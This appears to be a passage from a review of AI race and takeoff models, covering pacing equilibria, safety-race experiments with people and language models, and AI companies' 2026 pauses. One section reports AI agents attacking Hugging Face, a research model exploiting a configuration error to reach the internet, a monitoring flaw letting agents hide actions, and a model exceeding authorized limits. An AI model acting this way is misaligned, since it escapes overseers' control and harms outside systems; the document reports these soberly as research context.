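In the pacing equilibrium, the follower never slows down. It races below the threshold, where its speed adds no danger, while the leader lets it catch up. The equilibrium therefore requires a leader willing to give up its entire lead.

The slowdown must also come early enough. If two tied firms are already above the threshold, they pause only when the wait for safety to catch up is short. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest wait they accept is about 0.12 units of time. If r = 3 represents a discount rate of 30 percent a year, a unit of time is ten years and this wait is about 15 months. If the wait is longer, the firms race forever, even though they are following what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, because pausing would expose them to danger throughout the wait while their profits stood still.

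Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history of the race. Firms can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, as long as the payoff from pacing is at least as high as the payoff from racing.

The same kind of threat can support outcomes that are better for the firms and worse for safety. When the discount rate r plus a constant hazard is less than α, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can take turns racing, and both earn more than by pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 meet these conditions. The first firm to race goes straight above the safety threshold, so firms that cooperate to raise their profits may choose some danger over none.

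### Faster safety research

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by pacing. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.45. At g = 0.5, this is below both cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, so pacing cannot last. At g = 0.8, it is above both cutoffs, 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

This result appears to conflict with Stafford and colleagues' because the two papers describe different kinds of improvement. In theirs, safety research makes a hasty deployment less dangerous, so states become hastier. With a constant hazard, faster safety progress leaves racing as dangerous as before and lets firms that stay on the threshold go faster.

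When the hazard rises with D, faster safety progress lowers the cost of restraint, but it also makes racing less dangerous because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. In the example with r = 3 and a hazard of κ times D, the two cutoffs for κ approach 2 and 4 as the speed of safety progress, g, approaches the firms' top speed of 1. For any κ below 4, racing therefore remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. Fudenberg and Koh find that the lower cost of restraint outweighs the reduced danger, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain. More patient firms are also at least as willing to pace, because they give more weight to the high hazards late in a race.

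### Hidden models and the deployment lag

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L, between when a firm develops a model internally and when it releases the model. Until release, the rival cannot see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no danger.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can now race for a time L before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can race in response, but it has the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

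Pacing fails at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can last at any lag once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never reaches the upper one, pacing can last only up to a maximum lag. The paper's formula gives these values for the running example with a constant hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
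|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If a unit of time is ten years, the limit is between ten and eleven months at a hazard of 6 percent a year, and about six years at 9 percent a year. With these numbers, hiding a model for a few months would undermine pacing only when the hazard was barely high enough to support pacing. If profits, discounting and danger all changed twice as fast, every limit would be half as long.

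Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. Transparency makes pacing possible but not certain. With any lag, two firms that both expect a race can still end up in one.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is questionable. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a METR report on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal models were dangerous, a secret race would endanger the rival before it could detect the race. The cheating firm would also face the danger sooner, which might deter it from cheating.

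### Information about strength and information about conduct

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2013 that danger grows as developers learn more about capabilities, whereas here secrecy makes restraint harder. The two results concern different information. In the 2013 model, developers learn how strong their rivals are just before making their only choice, so nobody can respond afterwards.

In the lag model, the firms start level and know it, so they have nothing to learn about each other's strength at the outset. Each firm learns only after a delay whether its rival has kept to its pace. A firm can make its restraint conditional on its rival's only if it can find out when the rival stops restraining itself.

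An evaluator inside a company could report that the company had caught up with a rival, which might encourage haste, or that it had kept to the agreed speed, which would support restraint. Neither model includes both effects, so neither can be used to compare their strength. An evaluator that confirmed only whether the company was keeping to the agreed speed would provide most of the benefit while revealing less about how close the race was.

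### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper from two months earlier, is less favorable to transparency. In its model, two firms race at full speed until they stop for good. Danger comes only from advancing the leading firm's technology, so it ends once both have stopped.

A race can be very dangerous even when firms monitor each other perfectly. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends no later than when the hazard reaches the rate at which a firm could raise its profit by racing on while its rival stood still. In one example, the hazard at time t is 0.2e^(0.4t), and firms divide a prize according to their relative capability. With moderate rivalry, the gain from racing on is 0.8. The hazard reaches this level at t = 3.47, when the cumulative hazard is 1.5 and the probability of disaster is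 78 percent. If the firms always split the prize evenly, the gain would be only 0.3, and they would stop at t = 1.01, with a 22 percent probability of disaster.

If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection rules out this equilibrium, but it also tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

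This temptation matters most when firms suspect that a rival might never stop, whatever happens. In a version of the model where stopping immediately would be best for both firms, Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can then eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation. That equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help, at least when a firm that stops cannot start again. In the later model, firms can resume, which makes slowing down alone much less risky.

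### How far the pacing result extends

The theorem on pacing covers two identical firms. If a third joined and reduced each rival's profit as much as the second does, racing together would bring no growth in profit when α = 2 and β = 1, so by the same arithmetic all three would prefer to pace together at any positive hazard. But a firm that slowed down alone would still lose as much as before, so racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1. More firms could therefore have a stronger common interest in pacing and still fail to pace.

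Differences between firms are a greater threat to pacing. At a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm with α = 3 instead of 2 would get 0.526 from racing and 0.500 from pacing, so it would race and the danger would continue for everyone. This resembles Polborn's result that the player most eager to win determines the risk for all.

Nobody in the model chooses how fast safety improves. In practice, AI companies do some of the safety research themselves. A firm that paid to make the threshold rise faster would share the benefit with its rival, so each firm would probably spend too little. Safety researchers may also need the newest models to work on. If the threshold stopped rising whenever the firms paused, firms above it would stay in danger however long they waited, and would gain nothing by pausing.

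The firms also know exactly where the threshold is. If they slightly overestimated it, they could pace together believing they were safe while facing a positive hazard. If the hazard jumps to a constant level once the threshold is crossed, they would be in as much danger as if they were racing.

Finally, a disaster costs the firms only their own future profits, so they will pace voluntarily only if the hazard is very high. If profits grew 20 percentage points a year faster when the firms raced together than when they paced together, pacing could not last unless the effective hazard was at least 20 percent a year. If the hazard were a constant 15 percent a year, the firms would race, and the probability of disaster within five years would be 53 percent.

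Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took into account some of the harm a disaster does to society. With a constant hazard, a firm that treated a disaster as ten times as bad as losing its own profits would behave as if the hazard were ten times as high, so the lower cutoff in the running example would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

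## Do competing developers cut safety? Experiments and the record of AI companies

Most of the models so far imply that competition makes developers less careful. The evidence for this comes from a few laboratory games and the decisions of AI companies, mostly in 2026. In the games, people tend to copy a rival's carelessness, and some companies have written policies that let them relax safeguards because of competition. But neither source shows how careful the same people or companies would have been without rivals.

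### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the kind of race that Han and colleagues modeled, in which each player bears only its own setbacks. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other for "technological supremacy."

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and had an expected length of nine, but players didn't know which round would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players won 50 each.

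Winners and tied players, but not losers, then faced a random draw that could wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The table gives the expected points of a player who makes the same choice in every round, against an opponent who does the same.

| Cap on risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
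|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the risk of disaster is capped at 10 percent, being unsafe has a higher expected score whatever the opponent does. At caps of 60 and 90 percent, always being safe and always being unsafe form a coordination game, but a player can do better by being safe in some rounds and unsafe in others. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap, a player that is unsafe once against an always-safe opponent finishes half a step ahead with a 10 percent risk of disaster. Its expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie.

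Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose unsafe development less often with a cap of 90 percent than with a cap of 60 percent. They also predicted that participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both caps.

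They then added the 10 percent cap, at which participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for what had happened in the race and who the participants were. The groups also differed in their share of South Africans, who made up 69 percent of the group with the 10 percent cap, 23 percent of the group at 60 and 43 percent at 90.

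The evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment predicts much larger changes. With strong imitation, players are almost always unsafe at caps of 10 and 60 percent and almost never at 90 percent. The model fits the data best when imitation is so weak that, if another strategy earns 50 points more, a player copies it only 62 percent of the time. With that much noise, a good fit is weak evidence about why people behaved as they did.

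### Does falling behind make people less careful?

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just been unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing unsafely were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This fits the behavior of the conditionally safe players in Han and colleagues' model, who copy their opponent's last move.

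The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a participant was behind. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least this large if none existed, is 0.048 when the analysis includes the participant's first choice and 0.113 when it doesn't. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimate is in the opposite direction, and those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they call the analysis exploratory.

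The rules also give players who are behind a reason other than fear to be unsafe. A player who is certain to lose will face no draw, so each unsafe choice earns 1.4 extra points without any risk. Real developers that fall behind can still have accidents.

The experiment didn't randomize the opponents' moves, so its results can't show that one player's carelessness caused the other's. An experiment could test this by secretly having a computer play the opponent. More importantly for the race models, the experiment varied the danger but gave every participant a rival and the same reward for beating it, so its results can't show whether competition makes people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone or split the prize evenly regardless of who finished first.

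### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models, and was 56 percent for people.

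The models also responded differently to danger. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time whatever the cap. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe at a cap of 10 percent and unsafe 54 percent of the time at a cap of 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is roughly the strategy with the highest payoff for two identical players, because once the cap exceeds about 13 percent, they score more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

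At every cap, some human participants were nearly always safe and others nearly always unsafe, while each model's play stayed within a fairly narrow range. A model can also match the human average and still be a poor stand-in for human players. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, but its choices were hardly predicted by the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

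A short description in the prompt could outweigh all other influences on a language model's choices. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's appetite for risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

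Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger races.

| Players | GPT-5-nano unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

These figures are not enough to determine whether extra competitors raise the risk, because each combination of model, cap and number of players had only ten races, and the payoffs per round changed with the size of the group.

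In these races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With a prompt that encouraged risk-taking, it was unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest that the order reversed because unsafe players move faster and so tend to end up in front. This also complicates the human data, in which winners had been unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

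It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe but not if Q did. The seven main models may understand the game better, but we can't conclude that just because their sequences of moves look sensible.

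### Testing a shared disaster

In both studies, a failed draw wipes out only the careless player's earnings. Neither tests how people or language models behave when one player's carelessness can ruin everyone, as it can in most of the race models.

Researchers could test whether players become less careful when others bear part of the harm by running the same race with private and shared setbacks. A player who plays safe and loses the race would need to have something worth protecting, such as a substantial share of the prize. In the short races of Han and colleagues, such a player has almost nothing to lose, so making the setback wipe out both players' earnings would not be enough.

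Wargames can include much more of a real race. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, teams role-play governments and AI companies. A wargame can include a disaster that harms every team, and it lets players negotiate, keep secrets or break agreements. It can also reveal moves that a modeler hadn't thought of. But it can't provide a reliable probability of disaster, because each session depends on its players and on how the facilitator decides the consequences of their moves. A designer who expects a race may also write scenarios that produce one. And players face no real harm if their decisions lead to disaster in the exercise.

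Language models could play such games thousands of times at little cost, but the results of Pham and colleagues are a reason against using them this way. A sentence about an executive's character may affect the outcome more than the structure of the race does.

### Policies that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that rivalry can weaken safeguards is in the companies' own policies. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges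 that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's policy resembles the leader's behavior in the 2013 model with public information, where the leader is as careful as its lead allows. The policy is less compatible with the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because pacing requires firms that are level to hold back together, and a company that paused only when it was well ahead wouldn't do that. These policies describe what a company might do, but they don't show that it has released a more dangerous system because of a rival.

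American officials have made similar arguments about China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, who said when ordering the military to adopt AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." President Trump rescinded an order that required basic safety reporting from AI companies, and his administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race," called for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson point out that a race can also be an excuse for developers that would have given safety a low priority anyway.

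### Pauses and calls for pacing

The same companies have also slowed down. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

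In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after barring internet access and using teams of AI agents to search for ways out of their restricted environments. METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, separately reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

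In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Meanwhile, the companies began to ask everyone for restraint. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Berkowitz reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

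The companies still had reasons to race after agreeing in principle. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it continued its safety work. At the end of September, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

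Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in November, when it postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next flagship model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

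In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei asked for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that his proposals included independent audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies and government power to block training or releases. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would limit how quickly AI could speed up AI research. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new laws had been passed.

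David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. A rule that applied only to models above a certain level of capability would partly answer this objection, but it would exempt small models that anyone can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates.

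### What the companies' behavior can show

The calls for a common rule are weak evidence for the race models, since companies might also make them to burden smaller rivals. Pauses are better evidence because a company that pauses gives something up.

Still, most of the pauses followed incidents. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has private reasons to stop, including legal liability and the loss of customers. Its pause may show only that developers respond when they themselves are harmed, as they do in the models with private setbacks. It doesn't show that they would slow down to avoid a danger that falls mostly on others.

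Anthropic's delay in November is more informative, if Amodei's account is accurate. It suggests that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without an incident forcing it to. But several models are consistent with this, since a company might slow down because it has a comfortable lead, considers the danger very high or expects others to follow. Outsiders know little about how far ahead Anthropic was or how much progress it gave up. The delay also came after it had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, which may have made waiting easier.

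Above all, we don't know how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved as the only developer. Even without competitors, a company can be careless because it misjudges the danger or wants the benefits of AI soon. Public announcements are also a biased sample, since a company is more likely to announce a pause than a test it skipped to meet a deadline.

If companies disclosed how long they tested each model, researchers could check whether they spent less time testing when a rival was about to release a competing one. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the rival from other causes of shorter testing, such as faster methods.

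### Is there a race at all?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States and China are not in a race, because there is no finish line. They say that a country that leads in AI gains a temporary advantage, as it would with most weapons or products, and that it could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival.

Their main reason is that knowledge about AI spreads quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train their models on a rival's outputs. Anthropic says that three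 Chinese companies did this through more than 16 million exchanges with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, spread slowly, but these depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy.

This objection bears on the premise that the winner takes most of the prize. Suppose two developers compete for a technology that yields the same total benefit every month for ten years. The winner gets all of it for four months, until the loser catches up, and then they split it equally. The loser ends up with about 94 percent as much as the winner. In the moratorium game of Roussel and colleagues, the winner's advantage would then be about 0.06, and pausing would be the only stable outcome even if a disaster were no worse than losing everything.

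But developers act on what they believe the prize is. If both governments think that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, they may race and cause a disaster even if the prize isn't real. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can bring one about, because each country takes the other's investments as a threat and responds with its own. The two governments may not hold the belief equally strongly, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the belief is mistaken, correcting it could make the race safer without a treaty.

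Competition can also weaken safety when no developer ever wins the race. In the long races modelled by Han and colleagues, developers cut safety to gain a larger share of the market in each round. AI companies compete for customers and investors in much the same way, whether or not any of them can win permanently.

The objection is weakest if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead only if it were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. They also expect rivals to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. But even a short lead could matter during a takeoff as fast as the one Gan models, in which a developer four months ahead would reach the end of the capability scale while its rival was still in the first half. The value of winning therefore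 depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development, a factor most race models leave out.

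## Growth and takeoff models that contain no disaster

Three leading growth and takeoff models share a feedback loop. Investors pay for chips and research, researchers make AI software more efficient, and the resulting AI takes over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for the next generation of AI, and speeds up the research that produces it. A disaster cannot interrupt this loop in any of the three models.

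### Davidson's distance and speed

In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software:

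effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform 20 percent of them, though he considers any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. If the factor is 10,000 and effective compute roughly triples each year, the takeoff lasts about eight years.

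That estimate leaves out the help AI gives to research. Davidson then simulated human investment and its bottlenecks in more detail, still without that help, and takeoff lasted about 12 years. When he let AI automate research and the rest of the economy, takeoff shortened to about five years. He also varied the inputs at random to reflect his uncertainty. The median fell to about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. Readers can change the inputs themselves in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

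Davidson says his framework cannot predict events such as "AI kills us all if it's not aligned", though he thinks they may be correlated with events it can predict. He also thinks that by the end of the takeoff, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to", so the simulation ends at about the point where the main danger begins. The simulation also has no competing developers whose choices determine the speed of the takeoff, because Davidson assumes how human investment grows.

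### GATE, from investment to output

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, also explains where the investment comes from. Each year, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research.

If R is spending on software research, software efficiency S grows at the rate

θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ.

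Here θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. Hardware efficiency follows the same kind of equation. With the default values for hardware, doubling research spending makes efficiency grow 10 percent faster, and every doubling of efficiency slows further growth by 5 percent.

Spending on chips adds to the stock of computing power, Q, which loses about 30 percent a year as chips fail or become obsolete. Effective compute is Q × S, and the planner divides it between training AI and running AI.

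Training determines the share of tasks that AI can perform, f. If f₀ is the share at the start, then

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (share of the gap crossed, in orders of magnitude).

For example, suppose AI trained with 10^32 operations can already do 10 percent of tasks and full automation takes 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude. AI trained with 10^34 operations is two orders of magnitude across the gap, or halfway, and can do 55 percent of tasks. An AI can do somewhat more tasks if it works longer on each problem. In one of the paper's examples, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run an AI has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the compute used to train it.

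The compute used to run AI supplies "digital workers." Their number on any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Together with human workers they make up effective labor, E. With the default values, output is

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is ordinary capital and A is a constant level of productivity.

Tasks complement one another, so those that AI cannot do hold back output. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labor for a share f of tasks, while capital stays fixed and the people doing the remaining tasks keep doing them. With the default values, output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Most of the gain comes near the end of automation, since output doubles when AI can do half of all tasks but rises tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent.

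Epoch AI's announcement of GATE (2025) reports that economic growth in the model reaches 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year during automation. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately invests 20 percent of world output in AI, roughly a hundred times the actual share at the time. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises readers to treat the results as a description of the main forces, not as precise predictions.

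### What can stop growth in GATE

GATE models limits on growth but no disaster that ends it. Seven quantities describe the state of its world: labor, capital, the stock of computing power, the largest training run, hardware efficiency, software efficiency and effective compute. None of them measures how safe AI is or whether people are still alive. Growth can slow because hardware and software approach physical limits, factories cannot produce chips fast enough, waste heat limits computation or people still have to do some of the work. A user can also change the path of growth by capping the size of training runs.

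The planner chooses the path that maximizes

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) u(c(t)) dt,

where c is consumption per person, u is the satisfaction it brings, g is population growth and β is the discount rate, which is 5 percent a year by default. The discount rate makes later consumption count for less. It does not represent a chance that later consumption never happens.

A user could imitate a constant hazard of 1 percent a year by raising β to 6 percent, if a disaster counts as zero on the scale of u. But the hazard would be the same however fast AI advanced, and the simulated economy would still never suffer a disaster. In other growth models, the planner's choices affect the hazard.

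An optional part of GATE makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stall before it is complete. Automation never stalls in the simulations, because Erdil and colleagues require the true path to reach full automation. The planner can hold back investment because automation might stall, but not because AI might be dangerous.

Another optional part covers only beneficial externalities. One company's research also helps others, so companies left to themselves do too little of it. In the race models, the hazard externality makes developers go too fast. A real AI company creates both effects, so someone who studied only the beneficial one might recommend subsidizing research that should slow down.

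Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a planner cannot represent strategic behavior among AI companies, such as withholding or speeding up the release of new capabilities. They chose a planner to keep the model solvable and avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. Their long list of limitations does not mention disaster or misalignment.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, focuses on AI research and follows the leading developer through three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the developer's coding. The forecast for this stage extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, adjusted for changes in compute and staff and for AI's help with research. In the second, AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste, until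 it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The speed of the third stage depends largely on whether research taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research in six months, and each further doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If b is 0.7, ten doublings take 19 months, and any number of doublings would take less than 20 months. If b is 1.2, ten doublings take 13 years.

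The group's earlier model, published with its scenario *AI 2027*, had a b of about 0.7. In the new model the median is 1.2, but b is below 1 in 38 percent of simulations. These figures count only improvements in research taste. The full model also includes growing compute, which makes takeoff faster. With Lifland's inputs, the full model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding and a 43 percent chance within three years. After considering what the model leaves out, he raises these to 30 and 60 percent. A correction in January 2026 made the modelled takeoff slightly slower.

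Too little compute for experiments can stall the takeoff until more chips arrive. But the three stages include no disaster, and no rival whose progress makes the leader hurry. The developer's compute and staff follow projected paths. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to have a smaller lead than the one in *AI 2027*, but in a race model a smaller lead would also change how careful that company was.

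The 75 percent probability that Gan used comes from one of the group's scenarios, so the omission of disaster here does not mean the group considers it unlikely.

### Survival weighting

In all three models, every simulated path continues with probability 1, so none can end in disaster. Davidson's simulations differ in how long takeoff lasts, but humanity survives in every one that reaches full automation. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about inputs such as the size of the gap.

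To allow for that chance, an economist would multiply the benefits at each date by the probability that no disaster has happened by then. This is called survival weighting. If v(t) is the benefit at time t and H(t) is the cumulative hazard up to that time, the expected value is

∫ e^(−H(t)) v(t) dt.

Leaving out disaster sets H to zero at every date, so that the survival probability is always 1.

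Suppose an outcome is worth 100 to the world, but there is a 40 percent chance that a disaster happens first and leaves nothing for anyone. The expected value is then 0.6 × 100, or 60, rather than the 100 that a model without disaster would give.

This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a slower path has a 10 percent chance of disaster and otherwise leads to an outcome worth only 80, because the benefits arrive later. Its expected value is 72, so it is better than the fast path even though a model without disaster would rank it lower. The fast path would be better only if its risk of disaster were below 28 percent.

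Small hazards also add up over long periods. GATE covers about 80 years and has a planning horizon of about 160 years. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster is 45 percent over 80 years and 20 percent over 160.

### Forecasts that hold only if no disaster occurs

A growth or takeoff model that leaves out disaster is not usually a forecast of what will happen if no disaster occurs. Such a conditional forecast would be reasonable to make, and someone could multiply its benefits by a separate estimate of the chance of survival.

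Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and that a disaster follows 60 percent of fast takeoffs and 20 percent of slow ones. A model that leaves out disaster gives each speed a probability of 50 percent. But a fast takeoff without a disaster has a probability of 20 percent, and a slow one 40 percent, so if no disaster happens, the chance that takeoff was slow is two in three. A forecast that leaves out disaster matches one that is conditional on no disaster only if the risk is the same at both speeds, whereas race models assume that the risk depends on speed.

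Davidson's published takeoff times are based only on simulations in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. This condition excludes simulations with slow progress, but it doesn't filter out disasters, because none of his simulations can end in one.

People also behave differently when they think a disaster is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, and a forecast conditional on avoiding disaster should include such delays, because slowing down may be how disaster is avoided. GATE's planner has no reason to slow down for safety and invests heavily to automate sooner, so its path describes what an economy would do if everyone knew that AI was harmless.

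Leaving disaster out of these models matters most for the decades of rapid growth that GATE projects after automation, and least for dates early in the takeoff. If AI cannot cause a disaster until it can do nearly everything people can, the omission barely affects the forecast of when AI will automate coding, except through precautions that people take beforehand.

### Are there good reasons to leave disaster out?

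One reason these models contain no disaster is that they measure AI by the tasks it can perform and by its effect on research or output. Davidson points out that these measures do not show whether an AI is aware of its situation or skilled at deception. Modeling a hazard that depends on those traits would require a theory of how they develop as compute grows, and none of the models includes one.

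A narrow model can still be useful to people who worry about disaster. Davidson's takeoff time is roughly how long governments and safety researchers would have to respond while AI goes from useful to potentially overwhelming, and they need an estimate of it whatever probability of disaster they accept. But the model is too narrow for deciding whether faster progress would be good for the world.

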